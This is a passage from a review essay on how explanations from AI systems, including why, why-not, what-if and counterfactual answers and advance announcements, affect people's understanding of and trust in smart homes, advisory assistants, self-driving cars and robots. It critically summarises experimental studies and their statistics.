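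The advantage of why-answers shrinks as the policy grows, because each answer reveals only the rule that applied, such as one of the five lines in the care robot's policy. People studying examples in an experiment also don't have a mother living with the robot, so they have no urgent need to ask about a particular situation.

The 2009 experiment is good evidence that reasons help people learn how a system works and feel more trust in it, but poor evidence about what-if answers from a robot with a complicated policy. At the time, researchers in this area were mostly explaining rules, decision trees and simple statistical classifiers. Later comparisons in decision support and driving used different explanations and measures.

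### Letting people choose the case

Two of the researchers later built a more complicated system that let people ask their own what-if questions. *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application* (Lim and Dey, 2011) describes Laksa, an app that tells a person's contacts whether she is available. Laksa bases this on her location, her movement, nearby sounds, her phone's ringer setting, her calendar and who is asking. To ask a what-if question, the user edits these facts, and Laksa shows what her status would be.

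Twelve people completed the study, each taking about two and a half hours. They acted out situations on a university campus while thinking aloud. In one, the participant was looking for a book on a library's bottom shelf when her phone rang loudly with a call from a coworker. Laksa had reported to the coworker that she was available because it had misidentified the library as her office.

Some participants used what-if questions to test critical situations in advance. In another scenario, Laksa had shown the participant as unavailable to a friend. Two people checked whether their families could still reach them in an emergency and found that they could. An explanation of the friend's case would not have answered their question, because Laksa can show different statuses to different people.

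What-if questions also helped people find faults. One participant set her location to the library and her ringer to silent, and Laksa gave the status she expected. This suggested that the rules were sound and a sensor was wrong. Two others found the mistake quickly by looking only at what Laksa had sensed, so a what-if question was not always the fastest way to find a fault.

Users sometimes set up the hypothetical situation wrongly. One changed three facts but overlooked that her calendar was still set to "work", so she was surprised when Laksa showed her as unavailable. Another wanted to test the library but left her location set to the office. Laksa reasonably used the current facts for anything users left unchanged, but users didn't always notice those facts.

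Participants often asked a why question first when something went wrong. One participant complained about the "excessive use of negatives" in why-not answers, which may help explain the weaker results for these answers in 2009. Instead of asking why not, several people looked up the conditions for the status they expected and compared them with the current facts by hand, although a why-not answer would have done this for them.

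The explanations affected people's opinions of Laksa differently. After learning that poor location sensing had caused the library call, three people forgave the app because they understood how hard the task was. Two judged it more harshly because they wrongly expected indoor positioning to be as precise as GPS. The study had no comparison groups and was too small to show how common either reaction is, but it shows that people's trust after an explanation can depend on what they think should be easy for a machine.

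A larger experiment tested information about the future but did not let users choose the situation. *FORTNIoT*, by Coppers, Vanacken and Luyten, combined forecasts, such as the time of sunset, with a smart home's rules to predict what the home would do. If a rule lowers the shutters at sunset when someone is home, the system can announce in the afternoon that the shutters will come down that evening.

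In their 2020 study, which compared separate groups totalling 42 participants, people who received these predictions understood the home's future behaviour more accurately and had more appropriate trust in what it would do. This supports the idea that information about future behaviour can calibrate trust. But a forecast covers only what the system predicts will happen, so the daughter would learn about tomorrow's reminders but nothing about a fall.

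### A smart home that suggests a change

Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, compared why-answers with counterfactual explanations in smart homes and offices. They call the why-answers "causal explanations". Their software generates a counterfactual explanation in four steps:

1. It identifies the state the user expected, which is the foil. In their experiment, this was simply the opposite of what had happened.
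2. It collects the rules that produce the current state and those that would produce the expected one. If several rules apply at once, the one with the highest priority wins.
3. It looks for changes that would make a suitable rule apply, stop the unwanted rules from applying, or do both. It discards changes that nobody can make, such as changing the weather, if there are alternatives that the user can carry out.
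4. It scores the remaining options. It prefers few changes, recent events and few side effects, and it would rather undo something unusual than something normal.

To combine the four scores, the software measures how far each option is from an imaginary best option and an imaginary worst one:

closeness = distance from worst / (distance from best + distance from worst)

An option with the best value on every score would have a closeness of 1, so the software should choose the option with the highest closeness. Trapp's thesis says to choose the one with the lowest, presumably by mistake.

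In the paper's example, Alice enters her living room and finds the lamp on, although she wanted the room dark. One rule turns the lamp on after 5 p.m. (priority 4) and another turns it on after sunset (priority 2). Two rules could turn it off, one when it is sunny (priority 1) and one when the room is empty (priority 3). Alice cannot change the time or the weather, so the explanation is that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty.

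This explanation is false under the paper's own rules. If 1 is the highest priority, the sunset rule overrides the empty-room rule, and if 4 is the highest, the 5 p.m. rule overrides it, so the lamp would have stayed on either way. The mistake may be only in the written example, but software can catch such errors by running the rules on the changed situation before giving an answer. The explanation is also of little use to Alice, who would have to leave the room to follow it.

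### Six confusing scenes

Trapp and colleagues showed 17 people slides of six situations, four in an office and two in a flat. After each one, participants received a causal explanation, a counterfactual explanation and a slip that read "no explanation", and ranked the three. The thesis gives the results for each scene:

| Scene | Causal explanation cites | Counterfactual explanation suggests | Preferred |
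|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A speaker starts playing | No meeting, and people in the social room | A meeting | Causal |
| 2. A meeting room is locked | It is before 8:30 | It is 8:30 or later | Causal |
| 3. The lights dim to 70% | Only one person in the room | A device connected to the projector | Counterfactual |
| 4. The speaker stays off | No rule ran | No meeting | Counterfactual |
| 5. The air conditioning is on | Sunshine and closed windows | The door open for over ten minutes and a window open | Counterfactual, slightly |
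| 6. The blinds stop halfway | Button pressed twice, and plant lights off | Plant lights on | Counterfactual, slightly |

Across all six scenes, people ranked causal explanations first slightly more often, but also ranked them last more often. Eight of the 17 participants had no clear favourite.

The third scene best supports counterfactual explanations. The participant is about to give a presentation in a room that is too dark, and connecting a device to the projector would brighten the room. The causal explanation doesn't mention this solution. All nine people who had said beforehand that they preferred solutions to reasons ranked the counterfactual explanation first.

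The counterfactual won much more easily in the fourth scene, because "no rule was executed" explains almost nothing. Participants even slightly preferred getting no explanation to getting that one. The counterfactual at least let them work out that a meeting was keeping the speaker off.

In the fifth scene, the counterfactual explanation is a how-to answer. The air conditioning came on because it was sunny and all the windows were closed. If a window had been open, the air conditioning would have stayed off, whether the door was open or closed. The explanation includes the door because opening a window now would only stop the rule that turns the air conditioning on, and a second rule has to turn it off. This is useful advice, but it includes more than the smallest change that would have prevented the problem.

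### When both explanations give the same information

In the second scene, the rule that locked the door had one condition, that it was before 8:30, and no other rule could override it. Nobody can change the time, so the software could not suggest anything practical. It could only reverse the condition and say that the door would be open "if it was not before 8:30 a.m." Both explanations therefore cite the same fact. The paper's list of explanations and the thesis both show that this example is the second scene, although the paper's text says it is the fifth.

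The two explanations can differ when a rule has several conditions, because the counterfactual needs to reverse only one of them. They can differ even more when another rule could produce the alternative outcome, as in the projector example.

The explanations in the second scene had the same content, so people's preference can only have been about wording, and 15 of the 17 ranked the causal explanation first. They also rated the language of causal explanations much higher overall, at 4.24 out of 5 against 2.94. Phrases like "not before 8:30" and "not off" probably lowered the rating for counterfactual ones, and Trapp suggests having a language model improve the wording. For content, counterfactual explanations scored 3.65 and causal ones 3.53, a negligible difference in such a small group.

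### Preference without a measure of trust

Trapp and colleagues conclude that people prefer causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactual ones when they want to change something. The evidence is thin. All participants saw the scenes in the same order, and they preferred causal explanations in the first two and counterfactual ones in the last four. They may have needed time to get used to the more complicated sentences. Also, only the first three scenes, all set in the office, involved time pressure. Trapp acknowledges these problems and did no statistical analysis because the sample was so small.

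The study measured participants' preferences rather than their trust. The researchers told participants that every explanation was correct, which removed one of the main reasons to distrust a system that explains itself. They also did not have to rely on the office or the flat, or predict what either would do next.

Participants did not ask any what-if questions either. The software chose every hypothetical change itself, so a participant who wanted to know what the air conditioning would do if she left the window open overnight had no way to ask. The paper says that counterfactual explanations directly answer the how-to and what-if questions "most useful in proactive systems", and cites the 2009 experiment. But Trapp's thesis presents that usefulness as speculation by Lim and colleagues.

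## Counterfactual explanations of an assistant's advice

Unlike the smart-home study, some experiments have measured trust in systems that give counterfactual explanations. Most of these systems give advice on questions with known answers, so researchers can check whether people accept wrong advice.

In the two main experiments, by Silva and colleagues and by Röber and colleagues, the system chose the counterfactual or the researchers chose it for the system. Participants could not ask what-if questions, so the results cover only counterfactual explanations.

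### Fourteen questions and a picture of a robot

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) recruited 286 people online to answer multiple-choice questions with help from a virtual assistant. Each question came with a short story. In one, Jamie likes to hike in cool weather without insects or heavy rain, and her allergies flare up when flowers bloom. Participants had to choose the best season for her to go hiking. The assistant, shown as a photo of NAO, a small humanoid robot, suggested an answer. Seven of the eight groups of participants also received an explanation.

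The counterfactual explanation named the second most likely answer and described how the story would have to change to produce it. For Jamie, it might be that the answer would be winter if she enjoyed snow. The researchers wrote all the explanations, so they tested forms of explanation rather than software that generates them.

After five practice questions without explanations, participants answered 14 main questions. The assistant was set up to give wrong advice on five of these, with explanations that supported the wrong answers. Participants saw the correct answer and their running score after every question. At the end, they completed a trust questionnaire and a 30-item explainability questionnaire with statements such as "I understood the agent's reasoning". Each item was scored from 1 to 7, so the total explainability score could range from 30 to 210.

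| Explanation | What participants received | Mean explainability | Mean trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The second-likeliest answer and the change that would produce it | 177 | 64.7 |
| Case-based | Three similar stories with their answers | 172 | 66.2 |
| Templated sentence | The most relevant detail | 170 | 63.5 |
| Feature importance | A relevance score for each detail | 167 | 61.8 |
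| Crowd-sourced | The percentage of experts who chose the answer | 166 | 60.5 |
| Decision tree | A flow chart with three true-or-false checks | 164 | 61.0 |
| None | Only the suggested answer | 158 | 63.1 |
| Probability scores | A probability for each possible answer | 145 | 61.3 |

Counterfactual explanations were the only kind to score significantly higher for explainability than no explanation (p = 0.012). But the groups did not differ significantly in trust, in how often they accepted right or wrong advice, or in how many questions they answered correctly. Winikoff's pancake and drone experiment likewise found no significant gain in trust over giving no explanation.

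People rated explanations like "85% of experts agreed on this answer" as significantly more explainable than a table giving the four answers probabilities of 85%, 10%, 5% and 0%, even though the table contains more information.

As in the board-game study, equal trust was arguably the right result, since every group received the same advice. Explanations also had little chance to build trust over time, because participants were told that a different robot was advising on each question and couldn't be certain that one robot's explanation applied to the next. The daughter deals with a single robot, so what she learns from one explanation may still apply the following week.

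Silva and colleagues also suggest that people may accept wrong advice even when they disagree with it. In five of the eight groups, participants on average disagreed with the wrong suggestions, but the groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted them. This is weak evidence, because the people who disagreed may have been the ones who rejected the advice. The researchers would have to compare each participant's rating and choice on the same question to show that anyone accepted advice they disagreed with.

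### A correlation without an effect

Across all participants, explainability and trust had a correlation of 0.56. Silva and colleagues take this to confirm that an explainable agent is "inherently more trustworthy". But such a correlation can arise even if explanations have no effect on trust, as an example with six imaginary participants shows. Three receive no explanation and three receive a counterfactual one.

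| General attitude | No explanation: explainability, trust | Counterfactual: explainability, trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 138, 55 | 157, 55 |
| Neutral | 158, 63 | 177, 63 |
| Generous | 178, 71 | 197, 71 |

The counterfactual explanation raises the explainability score by 19 points, but trust averages 63 in both groups. Explainability and trust scores still have a correlation of 0.86 across the six people, because people who rate generously or sceptically on one questionnaire do the same on the other.

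Something similar probably happened in the experiment. People who received no explanations still gave an average explainability score of 158, well above the scale's midpoint of 120, even though many of the items were about "the explanations". Their scores must have reflected something else, such as their general opinion of the assistant, which would also affect their trust.

Some of the correlation could still be causal. If all of it were, then given the spread of the scores, 19 extra points of explainability would raise trust by 3.5 points. The observed difference in trust between the counterfactual group and the group without explanations was 1.6 points. With about 36 people in each group, the standard error of that difference is roughly 2.7 points, so the experiment was too small to distinguish an effect of 3.5 points from no effect.

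### One changed value or a range

A counterfactual explanation usually gives one changed value, which researchers call a point. It can instead give a range, or interval. Suppose the daughter asks about the call at 8:25, when 15 minutes had passed since the second reminder. The robot could give either of these explanations:

- Point: "Had 14 minutes passed, I would have waited."
- Interval: "Had anything from 0 to 14 minutes passed, I would have waited."

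Both explanations are true of the robot's policy. If the daughter wants to know what the robot does after five minutes of silence, she can find the answer in the interval. With only the point, she has to assume that the robot treats five minutes like 14. Counting in whole minutes, the interval covers 15 new cases and the point covers one.

An interval also gives some protection against small errors. Software that looks for the smallest change tends to find a point just past the boundary between two results, where a slightly wrong measurement could reverse the result. If the result stays the same across a range, the listener knows it does not depend on one exact value.

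But the ends of a range can mislead. The care robot's interval ends at 14 minutes because its policy changes at 15. Software may instead fix the width of the range in advance, so one end may not mark a change in the system's behaviour. For example, an AI might explain that it would have priced a house lower if the living area had been between 80 and 100 square metres. A listener could wrongly conclude that 70 square metres would not have lowered the price.

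### Estimating house prices

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared the two forms in an online experiment with 236 people. With help from an AI, participants estimated the prices of Dutch houses from ten features, such as living area, garden size and year of construction. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive no explanation, importance scores for each feature, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals.

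The counterfactuals described changes that would have lowered the AI's estimate by €50,000. Each interval spanned 10% of the feature's full range, so the software's settings partly determined its endpoints.

The experiment had three stages:

| Stage | What participants saw | What they did | Intervals compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 houses | The features, the AI's estimate and any explanation | Estimated the true price | Smaller errors |
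| 20 houses | The features only | Estimated the true price and predicted the AI's estimate | No significant difference |
| 30 houses | Ten features for half the houses, seven for the rest | Chose whether to rely on the AI or on themselves | Relied on the AI more often with ten features, but not with seven |

In the first two stages, participants learned the true price after each house. In the third, their score fell with every error, and a higher score gave them a better chance of winning a £50 gift card. This made their choice between the AI and themselves a measure of reliance on the AI, which Röber and colleagues call "demonstrated trust".

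Only interval explanations significantly improved the first-stage estimates and increased reliance in the third stage, compared with no explanation. The paper describes this as firmly establishing that intervals are superior, but the evidence is weaker. In the first stage, intervals reduced error by an estimated 0.16 standard deviations, which was statistically significant, and points reduced it by an estimated 0.12, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079). As Röber and colleagues acknowledge, the kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another.

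They also use the first-stage errors as a measure of understanding, although participants could see the AI's estimate at the time. Someone who copied that estimate could do well without understanding anything about the AI. The intervals may simply have encouraged people to stay closer to the estimate.

The second stage was a better test of understanding, because participants had to predict the AI's estimate for a new house. If a range tells people more about new cases, the interval group should have done better here, but no type of explanation significantly improved predictions. The task may have been too hard for the advantage to show. A range of living areas is easy to apply to a house that is otherwise identical, but the new house also had a different garden, age and location.

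The extra reliance in the third stage was probably useful on average, since people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. But Röber and colleagues used only one AI and did not vary its accuracy, so their experiment cannot show whether intervals help people rely less on a bad system, which is what calibrated trust requires.

### Ninety studies and a small correlation

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). They call this moderate, but it accounts for only about 4% of the variation in people's trust. Lim and colleagues' experiment, in which people who received why-answers reported more trust, fits the positive average.

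The narrow confidence interval describes how precisely the researchers know the average correlation, but the correlation varies much more between individual settings. About 78% of the variation in the results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The reported spread implies that the true correlation would lie between about 0.01 and 0.38 in 95% of settings. People who find a system explainable therefore trust it noticeably more in some settings and only slightly more, if at all, in others.

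These are correlations, like the 0.56 that Silva and colleagues found, so the average of 0.196 is not an estimate of how much adding explanations would increase trust.

There is better evidence on how adding explanations to an AI's advice affects people's performance than on how it affects their trust. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments with 7,706 participants, some of whom received only an AI's advice while others also received explanations. The explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, this is an improvement of about one percentage point.

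For counterfactual explanations, the estimated effect was −0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.21, which is consistent with a small benefit, a small harm or no effect. The effects did not differ significantly between kinds of explanation, so Haag's results do not show that counterfactuals are worse than the others. The average effect of explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05, and not statistically significant, in those with a low risk.

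### When the advice is wrong

A counterfactual explanation can describe a system accurately without showing whether its advice is right. Suppose the care robot advises the nurse to skip the midday visit, saying that the woman has taken her medicine. It adds, "Had she missed her dose, I would have recommended a visit." This may be true of the robot's policy, but the woman may have put the pill in her pocket. If she did, the explanation makes the advice sound well founded even though it is based on a mistake.

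Other kinds of explanations can have the same problem. In the experiment described in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. When Theta gave no sources, adding an explanation raised people's agreement with its correct answers from 67% to 78%. But explanations also raised their agreement with its wrong answers.

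Some of Theta's explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when Theta provided sources. However, only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction.

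Explanations do not always increase reliance on wrong advice. In an experiment described in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, but this difference was not statistically significant. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped participants tell right advice from wrong.

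An explanation can also raise people's confidence without improving their decisions. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation did not improve their accuracy, but it made them significantly more confident.

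*Silva and colleagues* found no significant effect on acceptance, so their result is closer to the null findings than to Theta's. Their participants learned the correct answer after every question, which may have kept them wary, while Theta's users received no feedback. A person living with a robot will often get no feedback either. For example, if the nurse skips the visit and nothing obvious goes wrong, nobody may find out that the woman missed her dose.

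*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that explanations can help people reject wrong advice, but acknowledges that earlier experiments had failed to find this. It notes that one approach had worked, which was to make people think more carefully about an explanation before deciding.

### When users choose the case

People might be more critical of a system they can test themselves. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) let some participants do this. All 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Four of the five groups could also use five explanation tools. One tool let them change an applicant's details and see what the AI would then advise, in effect asking a what-if question.

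The groups with these tools agreed with the AI in 85% to 89% of their final decisions, compared with 74% in the group without them. They also found the AI more understandable and predictable, except for the group that used the tools through a language model, where the increase was not statistically significant. But the tools did not significantly change how reliable people thought the AI was or how much they trusted it in general.

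Much of the extra agreement was with wrong advice. When people started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, those without the tools kept their answer 57% of the time on average. Those with the tools kept it 23% to 29% of the time in three groups, and 11% of the time in the group that used the language model. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people with the tools also switched to the AI's answer more often when it was right.

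The experiment does not show that what-if answers caused the over-reliance. Participants only had to look at two of the five kinds of explanation for each applicant, so some may never have used the what-if tool, and the researchers did not test it separately from the other four. Still, the experiment gives reason not to assume that people who can question a system will find its mistakes. A what-if tool shows what the AI would advise about a different applicant, but not whether its advice about either applicant is right.

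*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) reports a large increase in trust in a much smaller study. Fifteen people used two loan-approval systems, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. Each person received no explanation, a basic one, a detailed one, or an interactive one that let them ask questions and explore what-if scenarios. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation and 4.22 with an interactive one.

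With 15 people in four groups, each average may come from only three or four people. The paper reports that the groups differed significantly (p < 0.05). But if the groups were about equal in size and each person counted once, the published averages and spreads give a p-value of about 0.1. The paper also gives the number of loan scenarios as 5 in one place and 15 per system in another.

The trust scores came only from questionnaires, and the published averages combine the good system with the bad one, so the results cannot show whether interactive explanations made trust better calibrated. One of Sunny's observations suggests the explanations may not have done so, because participants were more accepting of the bad system if they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it.

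What-if answers can also reduce trust. Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, asked 15 people to imagine that a sample patient's diabetes risk was their own. They then changed the patient's age, weight and smoking status to see how the predicted risk changed. Trust weakened when the results contradicted participants' expectations. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how often this happens or whether what-if exploration lowers trust overall. Some of the distrust may be deserved. If a model predicts that gaining weight would lower a user's risk of diabetes, the model may be faulty, or the user may have misunderstood how it uses the other facts about her.

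## Explaining before or after the act: self-driving cars and navigating robots

People can reject a system's advice, but a self-driving car changes lanes whether or not its passenger agrees. The car can explain a lane change before, during or after it. Researchers have varied both the timing and the content of these explanations, and it is often hard to tell which made the difference.

### Four captions for the same drive

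*Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022) describes an online experiment on the content of explanations with 101 people in the UK. Two 2021 papers by Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, *Why Not Explain?* and *Towards Accountability*, cover the same study. Participants imagined that they were passengers in a blue self-driving car and looked at 24 picture sequences of the car turning or merging. In some, everybody obeyed the rules. In others, the car narrowly avoided a collision, crashed because another driver broke a rule, or met an emergency vehicle. Omeiza made the cars drive on the right and invented some road signs so that British drivers could not rely on what they already knew.

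Each group saw the same pictures with a different kind of caption. Participants then took a 30-question quiz without captions and rated the explanations they had read.

| Caption | Content | Mean quiz score | Mean rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | What the car did, the circumstances and the relevant rule | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| Why not | Why the car did not do something else, and the relevant rule | 20.2 | 3.34 |
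| What if | The outcome of an action by the car | 15.5 | 3.25 |
| What | What the car did, without a reason | 16.1 | 2.83 |

The what-if captions predicted the result of an action, as in "if we keep going, we will hit the green car". They did not cover what the car would do if, for example, a child ran into the road. The daughter's question about a fall is of this second kind, so the low quiz score is no evidence against answering users' what-if questions.

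The thesis is slightly more favourable to contrastive answers than Winikoff's summary of this work, which reported no gain in understanding. The why-not group scored 2.4 points higher than the why group, but this difference could be due to chance, since the published averages and spreads give a p-value of about 0.1. However, the why-not group did significantly better on questions about who had broken a road rule (p = 0.007) and on predicting the car's next action (p = 0.04).

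The why-not captions also contained more information. For a collision, they explained why the car was in the right and why it had not reacted in time, then stated the road rule emphatically. The why captions gave only the unexpected event and the other driver's offence. People who have just read a clearly stated rule should be better at spotting who broke it, whether or not the caption is contrastive. Winikoff's algorithm makes contrastive explanations shorter, so these results may not apply to it.

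None of the captions raised trust. Changes in trust did not differ significantly between the groups and had almost no correlation with quiz scores (0.037). Most trust ratings fell, and fewer people wanted to use a self-driving car afterwards. This may have been a reasonable response to watching one crash. The questionnaire's wording may also have contributed. One statement changed from having confidence in self-driving cars before the experiment to having "increased confidence" in them afterwards. Someone whose confidence had stayed high could agree with the first version and reject the second.

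### Seven seconds before or one second after

An older study, *Look Who's Talking Now*, by Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), tested timing. Thirty-two people sat in a Nissan Versa surrounded by screens and took four simulated drives, each with three unexpected events. The car did all the driving, and its explanations differed between drives:

- On one drive, it explained nothing.
- On another, it explained each action seven seconds beforehand, as in "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."
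- On another, it explained each action within a second afterwards, as in "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes."
- On another, it gave its reason and asked for permission, as in "Unclear lane lines, reroute?"

People rated their trust significantly higher after the drive with advance explanations than after any other drive. When Du and colleagues averaged the ratings for advance and after-the-fact explanations, the result did not differ significantly from the rating for no explanation (p = 0.482). They concluded that the car has to explain its actions before it takes them. Neither anxiety nor mental workload differed significantly between the drives.

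People rated the car that asked for permission as less trustworthy and less intelligent than the one that explained and then acted. But when they ranked the four drives by trust, the rankings of these two did not differ significantly.

The comparison between explaining before and after is less certain because the two kinds of explanation were given for different events. The advance explanations were about an oversized vehicle, heavy traffic and an approaching police car. The later ones were about a police car on the shoulder, a road hazard and a truck that had stopped abruptly. Someone who has just had a close encounter with a stopped truck may trust the car less, regardless of when the explanation comes. Du and colleagues point out that their result fits earlier research. Three experiments with advance explanations had found benefits such as greater trust or acceptance, while one that gave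 explanations after the car asked the driver to take over had found no significant gain in trust.

An advance explanation also does two things at once. It warns the passenger that the car is about to slow down, and it gives a reason. To separate these effects, researchers would need to test four messages about the same event:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Action only | "Changing lanes." | "Changed lanes." |
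| Action and reason | "Truck stopped ahead. Changing lanes." | "Truck stopped ahead. Changed lanes." |

Du and colleagues tested only the kinds of message in the lower row, so a warning without a reason might have raised trust just as much. The value of each message probably depends on its timing. An attentive passenger learns nothing from "Changed lanes", but hearing "Changing lanes" gives her time to put down her coffee. A reason can be useful before or after the act.

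Some evidence suggests that the content of an explanation matters when the timing stays the same. Du and colleagues summarise a 2015 experiment by Koo and colleagues in which every message came before the car acted. Messages that gave only a reason produced the most positive feelings, while those that gave a reason and described the action produced the safest driving. Descriptions alone produced the least safe driving. The participants still did some of the driving, so the results may not apply to passengers.

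### What newer driving studies add

In a survey reported in *What's Happening* (2025), 27 of 30 people believed that their trust in a self-driving car would improve significantly if it could explain its actions. However, trust did not improve among Omeiza's participants, who received explanations.

*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) examines when a car should speak to its passenger and when it should stay silent. In the study, 41 people wore a virtual-reality headset and rode as passengers in a simulated car. They watched the road, did a counting task on a phone with occasional breaks for advertisements, or watched a video on the phone. Under one policy, the car spoke as soon as any event began. Under the other, it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing. The researchers chose these responses in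 advance, and when the car spoke about an event under both policies, it used the same wording.

Passengers found the selective policy more appropriate, and it interrupted them much less, but trust did not differ between the policies. The selective car spoke less often, which explains some of the reduction in interruptions. The result does not contradict Du and colleagues, since neither policy explained events before they began. It suggests that a car can leave some actions unexplained without losing much trust, perhaps because a passenger who sees a pedestrian step into the road already knows why the car is stopping.

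In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) studied what passengers ask a self-driving car. In their first study, 17 people watched videos of ordinary drives, near-crashes and crashes, then typed questions to the car. A researcher secretly wrote the car's replies. Participants asked more than 300 questions, including what the car was doing, what it could do and how it worked in general. After incidents, they also challenged its decisions.

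A second study with 83 people compared four conditions: no explanation, a written explanation, answers to questions, and a written explanation followed by answers. People who received both understood the car's decisions better than those who received no explanation or only answers. This may be because passengers need a basic account of what happened before they can ask useful questions.

The experiment measured how well people understood explanations, all of which were given after the drive. The videos came from cars with human drivers, although participants believed the cars were autonomous. In one crash, the driver was rummaging through the glove compartment. The results therefore don't show whether a self-driving car could accurately explain its own decisions.

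Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2024) collected more than 1,300 explanations of 14 driving scenarios. They recommend that explanations include a car's purpose, such as "to let the ambulance pass", as well as the causes of its actions. In Omeiza's example of a caption without a reason, the car stopped "to avoid a collision with the green vehicle". This is a purpose, so some people in the group meant to get no reasons may have received one.

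### Announcements and what-if answers

When a car announces that it is about to slow down, it describes something it has not yet done, as it would in answering a what-if question. In both cases the car has to work out its own future behaviour, and a listener can later compare its statement with what happens. But the announcement is about the situation the car expects next, while a passenger can ask a what-if question about any situation.

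The care robot could tell the woman at 8:24, "You have not responded to two reminders, so I will call the nurse in one minute." She could then stop the call by answering, so the announcement is more useful to her than an explanation after the nurse has arrived. But the robot would make this announcement only on mornings when she had missed two reminders, and it would announce its response to a fall only after she had fallen. The daughter needs to know that response earlier, while she is deciding whether to leave her mother alone.

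A robot can also state a general rule in advance, such as "I stay out of the kitchen while someone is cooking." A rule covers many more situations than an announcement, including some the listener has not thought of. But the robot or its maker still chooses which rule to mention, and the listener has to work out whether it applies to the situation that worries her.

| Statement | Who chooses the situation | What it covers | When the listener can check it |
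|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The robot | The next action | Within seconds or minutes |
| General rule | The robot or its maker | Every situation in which the rule applies | Whenever one of them occurs |
| What-if answer | The user | The situation she describes | When it occurs or she stages it |

### Playing Snake while a robot moves

Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, tested a general rule as an explanation. Sixty people supervised Cozmo, a small robot on treads, as it crossed three large maps divided into squares. They had to press a button whenever it entered a certain kind of square, such as a comet on the map of space. The researchers told everyone which squares to report, and also told half of them that the robot "is programmed to avoid the comets".

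All participants also played Snake, a computer game in which the player steers a growing snake towards food and away from the walls and its own body. They could not pause the game, so looking at the robot meant taking their eyes off the snake. Someone who expects the robot to behave well can look at it less, which should allow her to press more keys and crash less often. Rosenthal and Carter therefore used game performance to measure neglect tolerance, a person's willingness to do her own task while the robot works alone. Game performance is closer to a measure of reliance than a trust rating is, because participants who looked away from the robot risked missing an error.

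The explanation had no overall effect on game performance, but its effect on the number of key presses (p = 0.045) and crashes (p = 0.014) depended on the map. On the first two maps, people who had heard the rule tended to press more keys and crash less. This difference disappeared on the third map. Rosenthal and Carter conclude that an explanation helps while a robot is new and that experience then takes its place.

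This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The differences on individual maps were not statistically significant, and everyone saw the maps in the same order, so the third map may simply have been different. It had five squares to watch for, while the first had ten and the second had three.

The rule did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the robot. Rosenthal and Carter suggest that questionnaires are not sensitive enough to detect subtle changes. Yet when the robot made an error, people's ratings of its dependability and their trust in it dropped sharply (p < 0.0001), while the drop in key presses was not significant (p = 0.08). The questionnaire was therefore more sensitive to errors than key presses were. The explanation may have changed how people divided their attention without changing their trust.

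The explanation was also misleading. The robot followed a fixed path without sensing where it was, and on two of the three maps the researchers had chosen a path that entered a forbidden square. If the explanation made people watch less, it did so by leading them to expect behaviour that the robot often failed to deliver. This did little harm, because both groups reported errors quickly and accurately. People who had heard the rule and then saw an error gave some of the highest ratings for "the robot was malfunctioning", which is sensible given that the robot had broken the rule.

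### Announcing an action, with or without a reason

*Effects of Proactive Explanations by Autonomous Systems on Human-Robot Trust* (Zhu, 2020) distinguishes reactive explanations, which a robot gives when someone asks about a past action, from proactive ones, which it gives before acting. Participants played a computer game that required coloured resources, while a robot behind them collected one colour at a time. They had to turn around and check which way the robot was facing to see which colour it was collecting.

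Each person played three times: once with the robot silent, once with it announcing what it was about to do ("I am going to collect red resources"), and once with it also explaining that the player was low on red and might need a lot of it. Zhu ran the experiment with 32 people and analysed the results of 21. Most of the exclusions were for sessions in which a researcher had to step in.

| Robot's behaviour | Change in trust from the start (on a scale of 0 to 10) | Share of time spent watching the robot |
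|---|---|---|
| Silent | −0.40 | 4.2% |
| Announced its action | +0.45 | 3.3% |
| Announced its action and gave a reason | +0.77 | 2.5% |

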